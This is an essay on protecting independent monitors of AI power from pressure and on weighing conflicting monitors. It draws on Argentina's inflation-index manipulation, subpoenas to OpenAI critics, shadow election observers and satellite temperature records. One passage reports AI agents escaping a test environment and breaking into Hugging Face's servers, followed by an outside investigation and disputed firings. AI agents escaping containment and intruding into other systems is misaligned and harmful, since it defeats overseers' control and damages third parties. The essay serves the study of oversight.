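Argentina's government took control of its official consumer price index first and acted against the private alternatives four years later. The National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC) calculates the index. Cavallo (2013) recounts in *Online and official price indexes* that inflation passed 12% in 2006 and that subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC and dismissed the people responsible for the index, including its director, Graciela Bevacqua. Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of domestic trade, had earlier pressed INDEC to tell him which shops it surveyed, information it was supposed to keep secret.

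Official inflation stayed below 9.7% throughout 2007, while expected inflation in surveys had reached 30% by the end of the year. Economists and private institutions began tracking the prices of small baskets of goods and found much higher inflation than INDEC did. Some provincial governments calculated regional figures that also contradicted INDEC's. The government replied that the private samples were small and unrepresentative. This was a reasonable objection to any one of them, but it did not explain why so many would err in the same direction.

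In February 2011 the government began punishing economists who published their own inflation estimates. Several received official letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they continued. Moreno fined consultancies 500,000 pesos each, about $120,000 at the time, under a law meant to protect consumers from misleading commercial information. He also fined Bevacqua, who had kept estimating inflation after leaving INDEC. He filed a criminal complaint against one firm, MyS Consultores, and in September 2011 the judge in the case asked newspapers for the contact details of journalists who had reported on private inflation estimates.

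Each consultancy had good reason to give in. Most probably earned their living by advising clients, who could still get an inflation estimate in private, so a firm lost little income by keeping its estimate from the public and risked a ruinous fine by publishing it. According to Cavallo, most of the economists complied. Seven provinces, which depended on the national government for much of their revenue, announced that they would stop publishing their own figures.

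### Ways around the fines

In 2011 a group of opposition legislators began to collect the consultancies' estimates and announce the average every month. They did not name the firms that contributed, so Moreno could not easily find out who had supplied the figures. He could not fine the legislators either, because Argentina's constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for opinions they express in office. For 2012 the legislators reported inflation of 25.6%, compared with INDEC's 10.8%.

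The arrangement needed both pooling and immunity. If the consultancies had announced an anonymous average themselves, the government could have fined whichever one announced it, and the legislators had immunity but no staff to collect prices. Together, pooling and immunity left a consultancy with almost no risk of being punished for protesting. In the game above, monitors at so little risk would have almost no reason to stay silent, whatever they expected the others to do.

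However, readers couldn't examine the methods behind an anonymous average or tell whether someone had pressured a contributor. Suppose seven firms estimated inflation at 25% and an eighth, afraid of another fine, reported 10%. The average would fall to about 23%, but the median would stay at 25%. Medians are therefore safer, as long as most contributors remain honest.

Others published from abroad. Alberto Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened a website with daily inflation figures for Argentina in March 2008. He later helped to found PriceStats, an American company that calculates inflation from online prices. In February 2012 *The Economist* stopped printing INDEC's inflation figure and used one from PriceStats instead. Moreno had little power over PriceStats or *The Economist*, and the prices were on supermarket websites that anyone could read.

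### How Cavallo measured inflation from abroad

Cavallo's academic study tested whether such figures were reliable. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, a program collected prices from the websites of large supermarkets in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, with an average of about 20,000 products per retailer. Cavallo took the geometric mean of the price changes within each category, then combined the categories using the weights from each country's official index. For Venezuela, he used a simple average because the data did not fit the official categories.

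The other four countries served as a test of the method. In Chile, annual inflation averaged 3.00% online and 3.19% in the official figures for the same kinds of goods. In Venezuela, the averages were 27.43% and 29.38%. The two measures matched less closely over short periods, especially in Brazil, where the supermarket had a small share of the market. But there was no sign in these results that online prices generally exaggerate inflation.

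In Argentina, inflation averaged 20.14% in online prices and 8.38% in the official figures. Over the whole period, the online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%. A second, smaller supermarket with richer customers gave a similar result, as did products under government price controls. The gap therefore cannot be explained by INDEC pricing only controlled products. Cavallo also copied the official basket of 45 basic foods as closely as possible, and its cost rose by 91% online and by 31% according to INDEC. When farmers blocked the roads in March 2008, online food prices jumped, but the official cost of the same basket hardly changed.

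Yet the official and online rates generally rose and fell together. An index built to grow at a third of the online rate each day closely tracked the official one. Cavallo infers that somebody was probably changing the totals at the end of the calculation, where only a handful of people would see it, rather than changing thousands of individual prices. He did not observe anyone doing this, and his data covered only food and household goods, which made up just under half of the official index. But a takeover of a statistical office evidently doesn't have to involve most of its staff, and those who collect data honestly may not know what happens to it.

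Monitors of AI power could also test their methods where the answer is known. If their estimates of computing capacity matched the figures of companies that disclose theirs, a large discrepancy elsewhere would be harder to dismiss. Getting data would be harder for them than for price monitors, because a supermarket has to show its prices to customers, whereas a company can sell AI services without telling anyone how many chips it owns.

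### What the official figure could still do

By 2011 few economists believed INDEC, but its numbers still had legal force. Payments on some government bonds depended on official inflation, so a lower figure saved the government money. Over the period Cavallo studied, a 100-peso payment tied to the official supermarket index would have risen to 135 pesos, while the groceries it was supposed to buy rose to more than 200. The payment would have lost about a third of its purchasing power, and its recipient could not have changed it by citing a better index.

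The official inflation figure also let the government report less poverty and faster growth. Officially, 9.9% of the population was poor, but adjusting the cost of the poverty basket for online inflation raised this to 25.9%. A similar adjustment reduced annual economic growth in early 2011 to about 0.5%, though Cavallo treats that estimate as rough. Low inflation forecasts may also have helped the national government avoid sharing extra tax revenue with the provinces. Cavallo thinks none of this was worth the damage to the economy. He suspects the government had expected the rise in inflation to be temporary and then found it ever harder to admit the truth.

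People ignored the official number when they could bargain. Even the government raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012, close to the inflation that private monitors measured. The independent figures were therefore useful to wage negotiators and investors, who could act on whichever figures they believed, but much less useful to bondholders, whose payments depended on the official index.

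The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in February 2013 for failing to correct its data. The government introduced a new index a year later, but many economists soon distrusted it too. The manipulation ended only after the opposition won the presidential election of 2015. The new president, Mauricio Macri, put INDEC under Jorge Todesca, an economist whose consultancy Moreno had fined. INDEC suspended its index and referred users to the indexes published by the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis while it built a replacement. It launched the new index in June 2016, and the Fund lifted its censure that November.

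The private and provincial monitors kept a usable record of inflation for almost nine years, and two local indices filled the gap while INDEC rebuilt. But they could not make the government correct the official figure, and the correction depended on an election that the government could lose. Someone who used AI to entrench their power might not allow such an election, in which case an accurate independent record might survive without ever leading to a change of government.

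### Subpoenas to critics of OpenAI

Nobody appears to have run a campaign like Argentina's against monitors of the concentration of power through AI. But companies and governments have pressured people who watch technology firms, while disputing that this was their purpose.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The nonprofits called the subpoenas too broad and a form of intimidation, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI issued them as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who is now a competitor. In August, Encode, a small AI-safety group, received one subpoena and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another in his own name, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*.

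Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so OpenAI had at least an arguable reason to ask about its connections. The subpoena requested any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode, and any communications with him or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin as saying that no such documents existed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics, that it had not sued Encode or Calvin, and that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver such papers was normal. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, a Californian law on AI transparency that Encode supported.

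A legitimate search for evidence is hard to tell from intimidation, because responding to a subpoena takes time and legal fees in either case. OpenAI has far more lawyers than a small nonprofit does. The subpoenas did not silence Encode, which kept campaigning for SB 53. The bill became law, and Calvin then gave his full account in public, after waiting about two months. If other recipients also waited, each might have thought for a while that it was the only target, or one of very few. A shared register in which nonprofits recorded legal demands as they arrived would have shown the pattern sooner.

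### Entry bans on European campaigners

On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country for allegedly pressing American technology companies to censor Americans. PBS's *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms* names Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner responsible for digital policy, and four people who ran organisations that study or campaign against harmful content online: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid. A body that published unwelcome findings about American AI companies could face similar treatment, although none of the five monitored AI power.

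The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that ideologues in Europe had organised efforts to force American platforms to punish opinions they disliked. The administration saw itself as defending free speech against foreign pressure. The French and German governments called the bans unacceptable intimidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025), and DW reported that Breton called them a "witch hunt". Whether platforms should remove more content is a real political dispute, and some of these groups had campaigned on one side of it as well as publishing research.

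The State Department also warned that it could add others to the list if they did "not reverse course", according to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*. This closely resembles the game, since each organisation not yet on the list could improve its chances of staying off it by saying less. A ban also affects people very differently depending on where they live. HateAid's leaders could continue their work in Germany, but Ahmed's organisation is based in the United States. *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that the government considered both Ahmed and Breton subject to deportation. Two days after the announcement, a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining Ahmed, who was a permanent resident.

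### The dismissals at OpenAI

Monitors often rely on a company's employees to learn what happens inside it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

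OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the company gave no further details publicly. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave him this reason orally, not in writing. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

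Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had been using the account for recruiting, with permission, and had asked for the access to end. They say that when she later opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable to humans. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. All three deny leaking information to the press.

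Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company that lets outside evaluators in needs some rules about what employees may tell them, and if OpenAI's account is right, it was enforcing those rules. But Korbak and colleagues also say the company was still writing its policies for the investigation during it. If that is true, other employees may not have known which conversations were safe. The letter warns that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. However, its authors had an obvious interest in the matter, and nobody has measured whether employees became less open.

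They also feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR or restrict outside evaluators much more tightly. OpenAI did not stop working with METR. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would assess the company's work from the inside. METR's first task was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, and it could choose what to examine within agreed limits.

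It is less clear whether the access was too narrow. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must inform the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such work yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

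Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This reduces the risk of publishing rumours, but it gives OpenAI some control over the kind of information it would be least likely to write down. One useful protection, announced in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal affected its conclusions.

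The terms of an investigation can limit a monitor before any dispute about employees arises. In a letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had let outside auditors see data on only one week of its agents' activity. Two monitors, METR and Redwood Research, took part in that audit, but a limit that applied to both could leave them unable to see the same activity.

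### Which defences would protect AI monitors

Pooling would probably help AI monitors most when they work from public data. Several groups could submit estimates of a company's computing capacity to a neutral publisher, which would release the median and the methods but not the names. Pooling would help much less with information from inside a company. If METR were the only outsider to have seen a document, leaving its name off a joint report would not hide the source. Pooling would also make it harder for readers to check whether the contributors depended on the same funder.

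Monitors can pool their legal costs without hiding who they are. In the game with four monitors, suppose a shared defence fund paid half the cost of protesting. A monitor would then find it worthwhile to protest if it thought each of the others had at least about a 23% chance of protesting, compared with 36% without the fund. Such a fund would be especially useful against subpoenas, because the cost of answering one may threaten a small nonprofit more than losing in court would. The fund should have several donors, since otherwise the authority could put pressure on it instead of the monitors.

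Legislators could offer the kind of protection that Argentina's opposition did. Members of the US Congress have immunity for what they say in their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put much of it into the official record. The Supreme Court held that the constitution protected this, but not his arrangement for a private publisher to print the papers. An AI monitor could therefore give findings to a sympathetic legislator, but the immunity would not cover everything the monitor did with them. This protection also requires a legislature with an opposition willing to use it.

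A monitor based abroad has its staff and bank accounts beyond the reach of the government it watches. But the entry bans show that such a government can still punish people abroad, especially if they travel or have colleagues in the country. Sanctions would reach further, as the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court found when he lost access to his Microsoft email. A foreign monitor would also have less access to American companies. It might be safest for monitors in different countries to keep copies of each other's data and methods, so that one could continue another's series.

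Public data gave Cavallo the strongest protection because he did not need the Argentine government's permission or help. To stop such work, a government has to remove the data from public view, which usually inconveniences many other people. Argentina could not have taken supermarket prices off the internet without annoying shoppers. But few people would notice if Nvidia stopped telling investors how much of its revenue came from its largest customers. Electricity contracts and building permits are harder to hide because local residents and power companies also use them, but they indicate only roughly how much computing a site can do.

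None of these defences would stop a law that affected every monitor in the country at once. A government could, for example, declare the capacity of large data centres a military secret and make it a crime to publish estimates. Because no monitor could hope to escape such a law by staying quiet, they might find it easier to organise against it before it passed than against a series of separate attacks. If they lost, monitors abroad could continue to publish, but they would have to rely on satellite images and whatever the companies' foreign customers and suppliers revealed.

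## What happens when monitors disagree

Monitors that escape capture and outside pressure will still sometimes publish contradictory findings on the same question. One might report that a company's share of the world's AI computing capacity is rising while another reports that it is flat. They may define the subject differently or measure the same thing in different ways, or one of them may not be trying to get the right answer. A reader who sees only the headlines can't tell why they disagree, and a company that dislikes one of the findings has no reason to explain.

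### Honest disagreement about companies

Some of the best data on honest disagreement come from ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. Like power, ESG performance is a broad concept that nobody can observe directly. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six rating agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores moved in perfect step. The average across pairs of agencies was 0.54, with a range of 0.38 to 0.71. For governance alone, the average was 0.30.

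Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99, while ESG ratings agree less. Berg and colleagues explain the difference partly by noting that creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability of default, and that companies' accounts follow mature standards. ESG performance has neither a clear meaning nor mature reporting standards. ESG agencies also charge investors rather than the companies they rate, so they don't face the same pressure as credit agencies.

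To find out where the disagreement came from, Berg and colleagues obtained the 709 indicators behind the six ratings and sorted them into 64 categories. They averaged each agency's indicators within each category, then used regression to estimate how much each category counted towards the agency's overall score. With all the ratings in the same form, they could divide the disagreement into three parts:

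| Source | What differs | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How agencies assess the same category | 56% |
| Scope | Which categories they include | 38% |
| Weight | How much each category counts | 6% |

Scope and weight are matters of definition, so by this count definitions account for 44% of the disagreement. But the line between definition and measurement is blurred. If one agency judges a company's labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers, Berg and colleagues count this as a difference in measurement, although the agencies may have different ideas of a good employer. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope. The split is therefore approximate, though a different set of categories and data from 2017 gave similar results.

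Kim and colleagues saw the choice of weights as a problem, but weights caused little of the disagreement among ESG raters, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an index of AI power. If AI monitors turned out to be like ESG raters, they would gain more from comparing how they measure each component than from negotiating a common formula. However, an index with six components might be more sensitive to its weights than one with dozens.

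Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect. An agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others, and this explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they allowed for the company and the category. Analysts at an AI monitor could easily make the same mistake. If they have already decided that a company is too powerful, they may see evidence of it in everything the company does, so it would be sensible to have different people score different components without seeing each other's results.

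Even when monitors disagree honestly, companies get mixed signals about what to improve, and a chief executive can do well on one rating while neglecting what the others measure. An AI company that looked powerful in one index and ordinary in another would presumably cite the ordinary result in its annual report.

### Monitors that are there to disagree

Bad faith has been much more of a problem in election observation. *Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) defines low-quality monitors as international observers who are neither willing nor able to report fraud. Many of them act as shadow monitors, whose favourable findings dilute critical ones. Its dataset covers 141 organisations that observed national elections between 2000 and 2020. Low-quality monitors were present at about 23% of elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality monitors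 stayed roughly level.

Election monitors disagreed about Azerbaijan's 2020 parliamentary election. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) published a 42-page report, which concluded that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, concluded in ten pages that the election was competitive, open and free. A third group, GUAM, said the election had met the OSCE's standards.

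Shadow monitors benefit from looking like serious ones. The Commonwealth's observers usually claim to use the same methodology as the OSCE, according to E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion*. EPDE's *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers* (2026) identifies 29 current or former election officials who took part in politically biased observation between March 2024 and October 2025. Their job titles made their praise look expert. Vague standards also helped, because a friendly observer could approve a bad election without making a false factual claim. Observers commonly judged whether elections were "free and fair" or met international standards, and the ACE Project notes that they were often unclear about what those standards were.

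It is hard to prove that a government is acting in bad faith from its choice of election observers. Sunn Bush and colleagues class observers from the Southern African Development Community as low-quality, and both South Africa, a democracy, and Zimbabwe, an autocracy, have hosted them. The researchers found only limited evidence that less democratic governments were more likely to host low-quality groups. Close ties to Russia and membership of authoritarian regional organisations were better predictors. Some monitors of middling quality would report fraud but lack the skills to find it, while others have the skills but are reluctant to embarrass their members.

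Governments have many election observers to choose from partly because they rejected a single official monitor. As pressure to invite observers grew at the end of the Cold War, states refused to give the United Nations a dominant role, according to Kelley's *The More the Merrier?* (2009). Kelley sees advantages in having several organisations. Some can act when politics would have blocked others, and when several agree, each becomes more credible and their influence grows. But their standards and biases differ, so they sometimes contradict each other. In a passage from the article quoted by Election Updates, Kelley also warns that governments find it easier to manipulate monitoring as the number of available organisations grows.

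In Besley and Prat's model, a government trying to keep a scandal secret finds it harder to silence more outlets. Once a scandal is public, a government that wants to confuse people about it needs only one monitor to take its side, and each extra monitor is another that might.

### What mixed verdicts did after elections

Daxecker and Schneider, in *Election Monitoring*, compare two elections that show why a government might want a favorable monitor. In Kazakhstan in 2004, the OSCE and the Council of Europe reported serious irregularities, but the Commonwealth of Independent States approved the election. The electoral commission's website quoted the approval at length, along with the more favorable parts of the other two reports, and there were no mass protests. In Peru in 2000, all three observer missions condemned the presidential election. Widespread protests followed and President Fujimori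 eventually resigned, although the tape of Montesinos bribing a congressman probably contributed more to his resignation.

Daxecker and Schneider's statistical evidence is weaker than the stories. In election rounds from 1980 to 2004, they found that governments with a recent history of fraud, and those that received more foreign aid, were more likely to have a mix of good and bad monitors. They also tested whether the mix reduced protests after fraudulent elections. Fraud clearly increased protests where two or more good monitors were present, but did not clearly do so where the monitors were mixed. However, the estimate for mixed monitors was almost identical to the one for a single good monitor, so the results do not show that adding a bad monitor made any difference.

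A later study with stronger results, *Competing judgments* (Morrison, Donno and colleagues, 2024), found that mixed verdicts reduced unrest after elections in 115 countries between 1990 and 2012. None of the countries was a liberal democracy at the time. The working paper, *Competing Verdicts* (2023), covers 504 elections that decided who would run the government, of which 328 had international monitors. Morrison and colleagues classified each monitor's verdict, as the news media reported it, as approval, a mixture of praise and criticism, or outright disapproval. They counted a disagreement when at least one monitor approved and at least one disapproved outright, which happened in 44% of the elections that any monitor condemned. A slightly different count in the same paper gives 46%, rising to 55% from 2000 onwards.

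They then counted contentious events, such as protests and violent clashes, from the third to the thirtieth day after each election. For an otherwise average election with two monitors, their model predicts about 12 events if both monitors condemn it and under two if one of them approves. In the main model, criticism has a coefficient of 1.81 and disagreement a further −2.26. Because the model works with logarithms, these translate into multiples of the expected number of events:

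*criticism alone: e^1.81 ≈ 6.1*

*criticism with a competing approval: e^(1.81 − 2.26) ≈ 0.64*

Unopposed criticism therefore went with about six times as many events as no criticism. A single approving verdict was enough to cancel the increase.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When Morrison and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between countries, disagreement reduced the number of events by about 80% instead of 90%. When they included elections without monitors, the reduction was about 73% and only marginally significant. In a matched sample of 119 elections, the estimate implies a reduction of 99%, which is hard to believe. The estimates also rest on few disagreements, which occurred in 9% of the elections with more than one monitor, or about 30 elections at most.

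The bigger difficulty is that governments choose which monitors to invite. A government that is good at recruiting friendly observers may also be good at preventing protests. Morrison and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the election, earlier unrest, censorship and repression, among other things, but could not adjust for skills that nobody has measured. Their matching made elections with several monitors more comparable to elections with one, but it did not make disagreement among the monitors random. Monitors may also have disagreed because the fraud was less blatant, in which case fewer people would have protested anyway.

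### Two experiments on friendly monitors

An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who hears which verdict. In December 2022, Morrison and colleagues asked 583 people in Turkey, recruited through Facebook advertisements, to imagine a presidential election ten years later in which the winner led by one percentage point and the loser alleged fraud. Some respondents read that both the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States had condemned the election. The rest read that one of the two, chosen at random, had condemned it and the other had called it free and fair.

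People who read about a disagreement viewed the election more favorably and supported protests less. They also seemed less inclined to excuse threats and vandalism, but those differences were not statistically significant. Only 14% of the respondents supported the party of President Erdoğan, who had won about 53% of the vote in 2018, so the result mainly applies to opposition-minded voters, who are the most likely to protest if he wins.

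A government that invites a shadow monitor usually gains a supporter but still faces the same critics. The experiment instead replaced a critic with a supporter, since the comparison group had two critics and the other group had one of each. Respondents may have thought better of the election because there was a supporter or because there was one fewer critic.

Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, tested the effect of adding a favourable report to a critical one. They asked about 1,000 Kenyans to rate a hypothetical disputed presidential election in 2032. A critical report from the European Union or the African Union lowered the election's rating by nearly two points on a ten-point scale. When the government then cited a favourable report from the East African Community, which other researchers class as a low-quality monitor, the average rating hardly changed, because strong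 supporters of the president rated the election higher and strong opponents rated it lower.

American officials reacted differently. Özkaraca and Pratt put 205 current and former foreign-policy officials through a simulated National Security Council meeting about the same election. The critical report cut their confidence in the election by 25 points out of 100. Confidence recovered by about 8 points when the Kenyan government attacked the critics' credibility, and by a similar amount when it cited the friendly monitor, but neither gain was significant at the usual 5% level. The attack also made officials less willing to continue aid to Kenya. Citing the friendly monitor didn't reduce that willingness, and it made officials more likely to mention uncertainty. Only about 2% of the officials contacted took part.

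If the difference is real, it is bad news for monitors of AI power. The people who would act on their findings are mostly legislators and regulators, who resemble the American officials more than the Kenyan voters. They are judging something they have not seen for themselves, and acting on a mistaken finding could do harm. A company wanting to delay them would probably do better to fund a reassuring report than to insult the people who wrote a critical one.

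The comparison with elections has limits. A government can refuse to let critical observers into the country, but an AI company can exclude hostile monitors only where they need its permission to see internal records. It can add friendly monitors, but it can't stop others from analysing public data. Protesters also have to coordinate within days of an election, before the new government establishes itself, while a competition authority can take months to work out which monitor is right.

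### How many alarms should be enough

Legislators could reduce the damage by deciding in advance how many monitors must raise an alarm before they act. Suppose there are five honest monitors. In any year, each has a 0.7 chance of detecting a dangerous increase in someone's power if there is one, and a 0.1 chance of raising a false alarm if there isn't. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently. If two alarms are required, a real change escapes only if no monitor detects it or exactly one does, so the probability of detection is:

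*1 − 0.3⁵ − (5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴) ≈ 0.97*

The other rules work out in the same way:

| Alarms required, out of five | Chance of detecting a real change | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.0005 |

If legislators acted whenever any one monitor raised an alarm, they would catch almost every real change, but they would also respond to a nonexistent problem in four out of ten years when nothing had changed. Requiring two alarms catches more real changes and produces fewer false alarms than relying on any one of these monitors, though an official monitor with the power to compel access might detect far more than 70% of real changes.

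Suppose a company sets up two shadow monitors that never raise an alarm. If legislators act when a majority of monitors agree, they now need four alarms out of seven instead of three out of five. All four must come from the five honest monitors, so the chance of detecting a real change falls from 0.84 to 0.53. With four shadow monitors it falls to 0.17, because all five honest monitors would have to raise an alarm. A single shadow monitor would defeat a rule that required unanimity. But if two alarms are enough for legislators to act, adding shadow monitors doesn't change the chance of detection.

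Shadow monitors can also mislead a reader who carefully weighs all the evidence. An honest monitor's alarm is seven times as likely if the danger is real (0.7 against 0.1), and its silence is a third as likely (0.3 against 0.9). Say the danger arises one year in twenty, and that three honest monitors raise the alarm while two do not. The odds that the danger is real are then:

*(1/19) × 7³ × (1/3)² ≈ 2*

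This is a probability of about 67%. If two shadow monitors also report no problem and the reader mistakes them for honest ones, the odds fall by another factor of nine and the probability drops to 18%. A reader who knew that they never raised alarms would ignore them and keep the estimate at 67%.

It is therefore useful to know how often each monitor has criticised anyone. Kelley (2012), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, rated election observer organisations as high-quality if they had criticised at least half of the highly problematic elections they observed. Reports by other monitors or the US State Department determined which elections were highly problematic. Power changed hands in 35% of elections with high-quality monitors, 15% with low-quality monitors and 12% with none. With high-quality monitors, 61% of elections were of acceptable quality, compared with just under half in each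 of the other two groups. High-quality monitors may have been more welcome in countries with better elections, so the whole difference can't be attributed to them, but elections with low-quality monitors were evidently little or no better than those with none.

Someone could exploit a rule that counts alarms and ignores reassurance by setting up a monitor that always accuses. With one such monitor, the two-alarm rule would need only one alarm from the others, and the chance of a false alarm would rise from 0.08 to 0.41. A second would set off the alarm every year. Kelley's data from 1975 to 2004 suggest that this is rare in election observation. They include many cases of leniency but no evidence that any organisation invented fraud, so Kelley regards the most critical verdict as usually the most credible.

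AI companies have rivals with billions of dollars at stake, so false accusations may be more common in AI than in elections. An honest critic can also be wrong. In 2019 the Organization of American States, which is on Kelley's list of high-quality monitors, alleged serious irregularities in Bolivia's vote count. Its report helped force President Evo Morales from office, and researchers questioned its analysis in later studies.

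Legislators would have to say which monitors count as well as how many. They could count only monitors that publish their methods and funders and do not simply repeat another's data. But whoever decides which monitors qualify gains some power over the findings, and could use it to exclude an inconvenient critic.

### How a rival found an error in the temperature record

Disagreement can also expose a mistake that a lone monitor would have kept publishing. Satellite measurements of the temperature of the lower atmosphere are a good example. The best-known record came from John Christy and Roy Spencer at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. In the early 2000s, according to Skeptical Science, it showed warming of only 0.09 °C per decade, while surface thermometers showed 0.17 °C. Climate models predicted that the lower atmosphere would warm faster than the surface, so either the models or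 one of the records had to be wrong. People who doubted global warming often cited the satellite data.

In 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz, of the research company Remote Sensing Systems, published their own analysis of the satellite data. The satellites' orbits drift, so they pass over the same place at a slightly different time of day each year. A satellite whose passes shifted from afternoon to evening would seem to record cooling even if the climate stayed the same, so researchers have to correct for the drift. Mears and Wentz found that the Alabama team had applied this correction in the wrong direction, according to SCNAT's *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*.

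Christy and Spencer corrected their record, which raised its trend to 0.12 °C per decade, and admitted the error in a letter to *Science* described in RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005). Outsiders had also found an error in 1998, when Wentz and a colleague showed that the team was neglecting the satellites' gradual loss of height, which had hidden about 0.12 °C of warming per decade. The team then found other adjustments that largely offset that correction.

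The argument about drift could be settled partly because both groups used data from the same satellites, so the gap between their results had to come from the processing. Both had also described their methods in enough detail for others to narrow down the cause. RealClimate notes that another pair of researchers had already traced the gap to the drift correction, and to one satellite in particular, but couldn't say exactly what was wrong. The question also had a right answer, because a satellite drifts in one direction or the other. Finally, the team that made the mistake accepted the evidence.

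But the records did not fully converge. Mears and Wentz put the trend at 0.19 °C per decade, well above the corrected 0.12 °C. R&D World describes a later study by Stephen Po-Chedley and Qiang Fu, who found another problem in the Alabama record. Fixing it raised the estimate of warming in the tropics from about 0.07 °C to 0.12 °C per decade, but two other groups' estimates were still higher, at 0.14 °C and 0.18 °C. Surface records, which come from thermometers that measure temperature directly, agree much more closely. Skeptical Science's *UAH atmospheric temperatures prove climate models and/or surface temperature data sets are wrong* explains that several groups' surface records nearly coincide and that an independent project, Berkeley Earth, has confirmed their accuracy.

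ESG raters have had competitors since 1990 and still disagree widely, so competition evidently doesn't produce agreement by itself. Most raters do not share their raw data, which makes it hard for one agency to show that another has miscalculated. There is also no later event, like a bankruptcy for a credit rater, that would show which agency had been right about a company's governance.

### Disputed figures on AI power

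A count of AI chips is more like a temperature record than an ESG rating, because each company owns a definite number of chips. Monitors that disagree about the count can in principle find out why. Epoch AI has given two figures for the five largest owners' share of compute, 71% and about two-thirds, and a difference in definition could easily explain the gap. If one monitor counts 100 units, 71 of them owned by the five companies, and a second monitor also counts 6 units of older chips that belong to other owners, the five companies' share falls to 67% though neither monitor has made a mistake. Readers could check this within minutes if each monitor listed the chip types it included, the date of its count, and how it converted one type into another.

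This works less well for information from inside a company. Anyone with enough expertise could reanalyse the satellite data, but only Anthropic and METR can reanalyse the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. If METR made a mistake like the one in the Alabama record, no rival could find it. Giving a second evaluator the same documents would help.

Monitors that use different data are less likely to fail together, but when they disagree it is harder to tell which is wrong. Monitors that use the same data can be used to find errors in each other's calculations. Both kinds of comparison helped in the temperature debate, where surface thermometer readings suggested there was an error and a second analysis of the satellite data identified it. To allow both for AI compute, two groups could work from chip sales and a third from satellite images of data centres.

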